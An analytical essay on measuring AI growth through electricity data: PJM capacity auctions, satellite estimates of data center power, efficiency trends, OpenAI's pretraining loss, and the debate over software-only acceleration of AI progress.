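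Lahvis and colleagues list PJM's capacity prices since the auction for 2024/25. OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* gives PJM's estimates of what the last three prices would have been without a temporary price cap.

| Year of delivery, from June | Auction price | Estimated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap |
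| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

PJM held its capacity auction for 2027/28 in December 2025, 18 months before the start of the delivery year. The forecast peak for 2027/28 was about 5,250 MW higher than the previous year's, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase, according to PJM (2025). PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that had not yet been built, Utility Dive reports, so the forecast raised prices before the load existed.

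The monitor also calculated how earlier auctions would have turned out without data centers' added demand. In the auction for 2026/27, that demand raised total payments by 82.1% but increased the capacity bought by only 0.7%. Without the cap, it would have raised payments by 278% and capacity by 5.1%. Few owners had more plants to offer, so nearly all of the increase in payments came from higher prices.

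Data centers explain only part of the increase. In the 2025/26 auction, they raised payments by 174.3% and capacity by 1.7%, which implies that the price without them would have been roughly $100, still more than three times the previous price. PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity that existing plants could sell.

Prices can multiply when demand grows slightly faster than supply for a few years, so a steep rise does not require explosive growth in demand. The auction price in PJM rose elevenfold between 2024/25 and 2028/29, while EIA expected load there to grow about 3% a year between 2025 and 2027.

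### How forecasts and caps distort the price

Capacity prices depend on utilities' forecasts, which depend partly on connection requests, so the prices are not independent evidence of demand. These forecasts have been too low in some PJM zones and too high in others. Lahvis and colleagues report that in summer 2025, large loads exceeded their forecasts by 14% around Chicago and 12% in Dominion's area, while none of the forecast increase appeared in three other zones.

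Lower demand forecasts can remove much of an apparent shortage. The July 2026 auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability target, so PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, Jefferies estimated that the purchase could shrink to 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM will recalculate the shortfall before it begins the purchase, which it now aims to do in March 2027 (PJM, 2026).

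PJM's price cap hides increases in demand. Between the last two auctions, the price fell 2.5% because the cap fell, even though the shortage grew by about 300 MW. PJM estimates that the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, instead of $16.4 billion. While the price stays at the cap, analysts can learn more from the shortage and the estimated uncapped price, though both still rely on the forecasts.

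### What is holding back supply

High prices have so far brought little new capacity. The July auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, about 0.4% of the total (PJM, 2026). With supply expanding this slowly, consumption in PJM could not grow at near 30% a year for long, even if every planned data center were ready to open.

Money is not the only constraint on new power projects. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study in which new gas projects in PJM waited an average of 7.4 years between applying to connect and reaching an agreement. Planning and permits alone can take more than three years. Among developers who asked PJM for more time between 2023 and 2025, 29% blamed permits and 23% blamed late equipment. PJM has since changed its connection process, and 811 power projects totaling about 220 GW applied in the first round, although many of these may also fail.

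Developers also hesitate because an auction guarantees the price for only one year, while a gas plant takes many years to pay for itself. If data centers use less power than forecast, the plant could open just as prices fall. In June 2026, PJM began matching large customers with suppliers to encourage longer contracts, often for 10 years or more. These would cover new plants, batteries or customers willing to reduce demand, and so would be better evidence of expansion than PPAs with plants that already run.

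PJM will hold its next auction in December 2026, for delivery in 2029/30. Power Magazine reports that the price cap will still apply, so if the price reaches the cap again, it would not show whether demand had grown a little or a lot.

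## Estimating a data center's power from satellite images and permits

Satellite images show what companies have already built, unlike PJM's prices, which depend on forecasts of what they will build. Epoch AI combines these images with permits and company statements in a public database, which covered 99 AI data centers in late 2026. It estimates their combined IT power at 15.7 GW and their total capacity, including cooling and other equipment, at 20.4 GW.

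### Finding a site and dating its construction

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for a data center usually starts with news reports, company announcements, social media posts or other databases. These may give only a city or county, so the researchers look through free satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a clearing with several large buildings and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for one data center can also turn up others, as when the team found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio.

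From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. It usually has cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

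Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days, weather permitting. Each pixel is ten meters wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, researchers need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or from local permits. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after workers finish the roof, which allows time to install and connect the computers. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until that equipment appears.

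Analysts can also use images to check a company's announcements. In October 2024, the data center company Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and an image from the previous day shows fresh earthworks. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished that month and that the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Khazna originally planned to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

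### Counting cooling units

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment gives an estimate of the computers' power. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

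total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is a site's PUE at full capacity. It is usually a little higher than the site's average because cooling takes more power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence about a particular site.

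One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4.4 kW of heat removed for every three gallons a minute, which gives 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

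With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the Omaha building would have about 191 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, its total power would be about 230 MW. The permit confirms only the cooling capacity, so an error in either assumption would affect these estimates.

The method can fail badly if researchers mistake one type of cooling for another. Epoch AI first estimated the power of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW because its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. A fan of a given size removes much less heat when it only blows air. The mistake was noticeable because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

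### Checking the estimate against permits

Data centers normally need air permits for their diesel backup generators. A permit for 50 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a site of about 150 MW if the company planned to back up its whole load. Many of the largest AI data centers have backup for much less than their whole load, so counting generators can underestimate their size. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

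A permit lists the equipment a company may install, which can differ from what it has installed. In 2024, officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

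The size of a substation provides another check. The local utility had said that one substation at Colossus would supply 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility later announced that it would supply another 150 MW. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

The developer Crusoe built the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses Oracle's computers. Epoch AI had six estimates of the site's total power, some from reported figures and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. If the highest estimate were correct, that figure would be 23% too low.

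### Converting power to compute

When Epoch AI knows which chips a site uses and how many, it can calculate IT power without counting cooling units:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. This method is more reliable, but companies seldom publish the numbers it needs. Epoch AI therefore usually starts with IT power and estimates the number of chips:

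number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × 1.74)

The larger factor also covers memory, networking and other parts of the server. A site with 100 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1 kW each would have about 57,000 chips. If each chip matched 2.5 Nvidia H100s, the site would have the computing capacity of roughly 144,000 H100s.

The researchers usually have to infer the type of chip from estimates of each company's purchases, assuming that chips come into use about three months after they are sold. The type of chip strongly affects how much computing capacity a data center gets from its power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power, 26% more than Abilene's 824 MW. But New Carlisle has about 20% less computing capacity because it uses different chips.

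### Accuracy and coverage

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means a range of about 71 to 140 MW. Larger errors are possible because, judging by manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's actual capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it.

When Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another estimate, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch AI had used some of these comparisons to adjust the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A fairer test would use sites whose true capacity became known only after Epoch AI published its estimates.

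On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the missing sites used power as efficiently as the known ones, which total 20.4 GW, global AI capacity would be about 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. The low end is below the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for late 2025, so this calculation is too imprecise to show that capacity has grown.

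The database's total is also a poor measure of growth. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with 44% of it. Much of the increase in recorded capacity therefore came from adding sites to the list. Following the same group of sites over time avoids this problem, as does tracking only the largest.

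### The largest site

The record for IT power at a single data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 130% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, about every seven months, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

An error of a factor of 1.4 at one site equals about five months of growth at this rate. It could misdate a record by that much, but it could not create two years of rapid growth. The ranking can also change quickly. On November 6, New Carlisle led with 1,037 MW, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A later update put Colossus 2 first with 1,246 MW.

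Current building plans suggest that the IT power of the largest data center will soon grow more slowly. If it kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Fairwater in Wisconsin, with about 2.3 GW. That would mean a doubling time of about 21 months, though it could be shorter if a company expands a site or builds a new one unusually fast.

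The record is also a poor measure of total growth. Companies could build ten new 1 GW sites without breaking it. They could also set a new record just by putting in one place the chips they would otherwise have spread over several.

### How far ahead construction is visible

Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Its database includes planned data centers only if construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely, so it usually gives two or three years' warning. Connection requests may give earlier warning, but most are for projects that have not reached this stage.

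Epoch AI's November 2025 forecasts provide a rough test. Epoch expected five sites to reach 1 GW of total power during 2026. The last column below shows its late-2026 estimates of IT power multiplied by its standard peak PUE for each type of company.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Estimated total power, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.2 GW |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.7 GW |
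| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 | 0.8 GW |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 GW |
| Oracle, Abilene | July 2026 | 1.2 GW |

Three of the five had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville borderline, and it may have revised its view of the site's size as well as its schedule. Colossus 2 was probably late too, since in April it had only about half the computing capacity it had in early November. Epoch AI expects its dates to be within three months of the correct date 80% of the time for record-sized sites, and within six months for others. It considers delays more likely than early openings.

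### The dispute over projects due in 2026

In April 2026, Bloomberg published figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that about 12 GW of data centers were due to open in the United States that year, but only about 5 GW were under construction. Other outlets then reported that half of the capacity planned for that year faced delay or cancellation.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject this conclusion in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work at SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data center construction. They estimate from satellite images that the two biggest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis had changed its end-of-2026 forecast over the previous six months by only about 1% for data centers that large cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those that developers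 build to rent out.

Much of the disagreement is about which projects count as due in 2026. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. A tracker that includes the announced capacity will record a 300 MW delay, whereas SemiAnalysis never expected the project to open in 2026. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW site in 2026, but some public estimates listed the full 1.2 GW for that year.

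SemiAnalysis's argument is plausible, but a forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong. The firm also has a commercial interest in showing that free estimates are unreliable. Comparing its forecast with the capacity running at the end of 2026 will be a better test.

Projects under construction also run late, and images can show this before a company admits it. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius expected 100 MW by the end of 2025. In September, an executive at its developer said the first 50 MW building was almost ready, but an image from December 15 shows that half of its chillers were still missing. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that only about 25 MW was running. In Denton, Texas, images of completed buildings without chillers were a similar early sign that the developer Core Scientific would miss its target.

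Other delays appear only in official records. Oracle said in June that a Stargate campus in New Mexico would open in the first half of 2027. The site needs a new gas pipeline to fuel its own power plant, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues therefore expect no power there until 2029. Epoch AI's November list still gives 2028 as the completion date for the whole campus, with 1,750 MW of IT power.

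The data center research group Uptime Institute is more pessimistic about early plans. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), it expects developers to build half of all proposed sites above 100 MW, and half of the built sites to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in active use. This figure leaves out the power used by built sites that fall short of their plans. If those sites reached half their planned capacity on average, the total would be 37.5%.

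### How hard a site is to fake or hide

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking equipment and $12 billion to land, buildings, power and cooling. A company that faked a data center by building everything except the computers would therefore still spend about $12 billion per gigawatt. Clearing land and putting up a shell cost far less, so images of early construction are weaker evidence of commitment than images of installed chillers.

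A large data center has to release its heat, which makes the site hard to hide and its power possible to estimate. But an unusual cooling system can make a site hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centers, which can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies fit more computing power into each building. Substations can also be hard to spot, as in China and the Gulf, where they are often inside buildings.

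A company could also avoid attention by using smaller sites. Twenty data centers of 50 MW would have the same capacity as a 1 GW campus, but each would be below the roughly 100 MW that Epoch AI generally requires for its list of American sites. Some could be in existing buildings in cities, where a satellite image might show nothing unusual. Training a model across many sites is harder than training it on a single campus, but companies could answer customers' questions from separate sites without linking them.

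Shell companies hide a site's owner more easily than its size. In New Mexico, a company called Acoma, LLC applied for the air permits for Oracle's campus, and another called Green Chile Ventures signed the pipeline agreement. A search of permit databases for "Oracle" could have missed both. The tenant's name at a rented site is often secret too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the Chinese technology company ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at one large site in Inner Mongolia.

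### What is visible in China

Researchers have fewer public permits for data centers in China, so they rely more on images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, which suggests that they do not hold powerful AI chips. Four complete buildings in the other zones have dense rows of cooling equipment, enough for about 286 MW of IT power.

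Some images also show signs that the buildings are running. Water vapor is visible above at least one cooling tower, and several fans have colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates each building from evidence of this kind. Work on the land began in October 2023.

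| Building | Main evidence | Start of operation | Campus IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete exterior, moving fans | June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 | Complete exterior, moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 87 MW |
| 5 | Complete exterior, moving fans | August 2026 | 170 MW |
| 2 | Government notice of completion, plus three months to install servers | December 2026 (forecast) | 216 MW |
| 6 | Construction times of similar buildings | February 2028 (forecast) | 351 MW |

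The dates for the first three buildings are the dates of the images. Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the campus, so a building could have been running for months before an image showed its fans moving.

The first four buildings have cooling for 286 MW, but the table lists them at only 216 MW. Epoch AI reduced the estimate because computers reportedly fill only about 76% of the rack space in the surrounding district. If Huawei's buildings are fuller than their neighbors, the true figure is higher.

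Computing capacity is much less certain. Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings now running have the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They had to infer the mix of chips from Huawei's sales and assume a four-month delay between sale and use. Their estimate was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and the later update to Colossus 2 lowers that share to about 5.5%. Horinger has about 14% as much IT power as Colossus 2, so an analyst who compared only power would think Huawei's site was two and a half times as capable as it is.

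Horinger's construction speed and cooling are both atypical of the region. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus called Galaxy whose owner built the first 120 MW within a year. At that pace, images of cleared land would give only months of warning. Galaxy also has no central chiller plant, which Tan and colleagues say is common in Inner Mongolia. A model based on chillers could therefore give wrong estimates for a whole group of sites, and correcting them would require site visits.

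### Capacity, use and purpose

Epoch AI's figures are for capacity, and average use is typically 60–80% of that because of maintenance and idle time. At those load factors, the 99 sites in its database would consume between 107 and 143 TWh a year. The 36 TWh difference is more than the increase in Virginia's annual commercial electricity sales between 2019 and 2025.

Images cannot narrow this range much. Water vapor or a moving fan shows that a building is releasing heat, but the fan may turn whether the computers are half or fully busy. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a building is running, but someone has to fly the drone near the site, and each flight covers only one moment. Meter readings would measure use far better, but utilities rarely publish them for individual customers.

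It is even harder to determine what a data center's chips are used for. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell the number and type of chips from them. Neither an exact chip count nor a meter reading would show what the chips were doing. Several companies may also share a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, and the images don't show how they divide the machines.

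## How efficiency gains separate electricity use from AI capability

Even an exact record of the power every AI data center draws would be a poor measure of AI progress. Developers get more computing from each watt every year, and better AI from each unit of computing. Adding cooling to the earlier equation for effective compute gives:

effective compute = site power ÷ PUE × utilization × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

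PUE and utilization have fixed limits, so they cannot separate power from AI progress for long.

### Cooling and utilization

A data center with a PUE of 1.5 uses a third of its power for cooling and other overheads. Cutting PUE to 1.1 would give the computers 36% more power from the same grid connection. The average PUE in the Uptime Institute's industry surveys fell from about 2.5 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2013, but was still 1.56 in 2024. Google reported an average of 1.09 for its own data centers that year. Since PUE cannot fall below 1, further cuts could give Google's computers at most 9% more power.

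Utilization, the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into useful work, has no steady trend either. Google calculated that it was about 21% when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and 46% when Google trained PaLM in 2022. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Raising utilization from 35% to 50% would increase useful computing by 43%. Some of that gain would appear in electricity data, because busier chips draw more power.

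### Computing per watt

Hardware efficiency has improved steadily for years. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an improvement of about 1.3 times a year for leading AI chips. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that the performance of 500 AI supercomputers in an older Epoch AI dataset grew 2.5 times a year, while their power needs doubled each year. Their computing per watt therefore grew at a similar rate, about 1.25 times a year.

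Epoch AI's records for single data centers give a more recent estimate. The power record doubles every ten months and the computing record every seven:

power: 2^(12 ÷ 10) = 2.3 times a year

computing: 2^(12 ÷ 7) = 3.3 times a year

computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = about 1.4 times a year

This estimate is sensitive to rounding. If the true doubling times are between 9.5 and 10.5 months for power and between 6.5 and 7.5 months for computing, hardware efficiency could be improving by 1.26 to 1.63 times a year. The data therefore do not show that it is improving faster than the older rate of 1.3 times a year.

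The site with the most power can also differ from the site with the most computing capacity. In early November 2026, New Carlisle had the most IT power, but Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity. The table combines Epoch AI's power estimates for that month with computing estimates and forecasts Epoch had made by June. Computing capacity is measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | H100 equivalents per MW |
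|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 820,000 | About 800 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,100,000 | About 1,200 |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,000,000 | About 1,200 |

The difference between New Carlisle and the other two sites equals more than a year of progress in hardware efficiency. If Amazon's share of the world's AI chips rose or fell, total computing per watt would change even if no manufacturer improved its products.

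### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computing a new method needs to match an older model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold yearly improvement.

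The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard, offers newer evidence. Everyone uses eight H100s, so the hardware cannot improve. The record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, according to 4o4-ai, a website that summarizes METR's research note on the contest. If the server draws about 10 kW, the energy for one run fell from 7.5 kWh to 0.24 kWh.

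The speedrun's pace works out to a gain of about 6.6-fold a year, although some of that comes from using the chips more fully. The model has only 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and methods that suit it may not work as well on models thousands of times larger. The public record also leaves out failed ideas, which also used computing power.

The table counts doublings to show how much of the growth appears in electricity data. It uses Epoch AI's two records and the eight-month estimate for algorithms.

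| Source of growth | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the largest site | 10 months | 1.2 |
| Computing per watt | About 23 months | 0.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 8 months | 1.5 |
| Effective compute | Under 4 months | 3.2 |

Growth in power accounts for 1.2 of the 3.2 yearly doublings of effective compute, or 37%. That share would be 27% at the speedrun's pace and 47% at the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' range. If companies stopped adding power, effective compute would still grow fourfold each year for as long as the other two trends lasted.

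Anthropic's training runs suggest that a leading model can require little power. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 35% utilization, about 33,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days. At 1,500 watts per chip, the run would need 50 MW and use about 120 gigawatt-hours, or 0.003% of the electricity the US power sector generates in a year.

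New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has about twenty times that much power. Most of a company's electricity can therefore go to answering customers, running experiments and training models it never releases. An outsider who sees a new 1 GW site cannot infer that the next model will take twenty times as much computing as the last.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of its AI progress that does not depend on power or chip counts, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use this measure in shared safety standards.

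Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, find the logarithm, average the results and reverse the sign:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

OpenAI measured its models' loss, where lower is better, on code from its own software that it had kept out of their training data. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

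To measure the acceleration in 2026, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Reducing loss from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

The size of the change is uncertain because only a few models came out after the break. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because its loss was already falling, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

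The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little test data and may not have adjusted for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it could distort the early part of the curve but would not explain a break in 2026.

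Loss also leaves out a large part of AI progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability at a given loss still rises among models that anyone can download, about half as fast as at the frontier.

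Capability indexes show a break in trend at a different time. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models have improved two to three times faster than the earlier trend. But neither Epoch's main index nor METR's shows another break in early 2026. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use long answers, which affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss.

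### Looking for a matching break in power

If extra power explained the whole change in OpenAI's loss, the increase in power would be impossible to miss. With a given training method, each doubling of computing lowers loss by about the same amount as the last doubling, or by less. For loss to fall seven times faster, computing would have to double at least seven times as often. Power that had been doubling every ten months would have to double about every six weeks, growing about 80-fold in nine months.

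No public series shows anything like this. The table uses Epoch AI's record of computing capacity at the largest site. The November 2026 figure comes from Cottier and Bye's comparison of Colossus 2 with Huawei's campus.

| Period | Record at the start and end, in H100 equivalents | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 – June 2025 | 80,000 to 300,000 | 5.5 months |
| June – December 2025 | 300,000 to 470,000 | 9 months |
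| December 2025 – May 2026 | 470,000 to 760,000 | 7.5 months |
| May – November 2026 | 760,000 to 1,160,000 | 9 months |

Growth was fastest at the start, well before the break in loss. Epoch AI's later, higher estimate for Colossus 2 would shorten the last doubling time to about six and a half months, still close to the long-term trend. The power record also fits a single trend from mid-2024 to September 2026.

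Estimates of global AI power capacity are too uncertain to help identify explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. If computing per watt rose 1.4-fold in a year, the 30 GW of capacity in late 2025 would have grown to about 70 GW a year later. That is slightly above the range of 26 to 68 GW implied by Epoch AI's site database, but the difference is not evidence of a sudden acceleration in power.

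The sites OpenAI uses are a closer match. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, one of these sites, opened in October 2025 with capacity equal to 370,000 H100s, then the largest in the world. Stargate Abilene grew from nothing in June 2025 to 250,000 H100 equivalents by late December. OpenAI's largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, according to gw, so a run that began at either site that autumn could have produced a model by early 2026.

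This timing fits gw's view that OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs just as more chips became available. But it does not show that OpenAI trained the models at these sites, and even several doublings of computing power would explain only part of the change. The rest must come from better methods or data, or from moving chips from other work to pretraining. Reassigning chips would leave a company's electricity use about the same.

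### Can AI speed up on fixed hardware?

Some researchers expect AI to improve its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. They call this a software-only intelligence explosion. AI systems would take over AI research, and each improvement would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which would find further improvements.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that the outcome in many models depends on a number called *r*. It compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it:

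r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If doubling the research effort doubles efficiency once, r is 1. On fixed hardware, research effort then grows in step with efficiency, and a simple version of the model gives:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × efficiency^(1 − 1 ÷ r)

With an r of 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 21% less time than the one before. If the first took three months, the second would take about 2.4 months and the third about 1.9, and doublings would keep getting faster until efficiency reached some physical limit. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

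In Davidson's illustrative scenarios, software improves explosively within five to eight months of full automation if r is above 1. If the power of the largest data center kept growing at its recent pace, it would rise by only 40–75% in that time.

The opposing view is that AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and programming and five days of test runs on a full cluster. AI that finished the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace of research. More automated researchers would not help if they were waiting for the same chips.

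Better algorithms can also reduce the computing that each experiment needs, so fixed hardware could support more experiments over time. The main dispute is whether small experiments are good enough. Many methods are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small models and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run that uses 100,000 times as much computing.

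Algorithms that save more computing at larger scales can make past progress look more self-sustaining than it was. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved by a factor of 3.3. But if the company had used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ calculations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result. Without extra computing, efficiency would therefore have improved by a factor of only 2.5.

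In the example, this correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter, though Davidson considers it small. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below the threshold for an explosion, while an estimate of 2 would stay well above it. The correction matters only if r is close to 1, and AI companies have not published the data needed to tell whether it is.

Recent evidence supports the milder claim that software can improve quickly without a matching rise in electricity use. The NanoGPT speedrun is an example on fixed hardware, and METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up. But no leading company has done its research on a fixed number of chips. Between June 2025 and March 2026, capacity at New Carlisle alone rose from 300,000 to 690,000 H100 equivalents.

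The two views predict different patterns in electricity data.

| | Software can accelerate alone | Experiments need ever more computing |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI progress speeds up | Power stays on its old trend | Power grows faster |
| While it speeds up | Capability pulls away from power | Capability and power rise together |
| If construction slows | AI progress can continue to accelerate | AI progress slows within a year or two |
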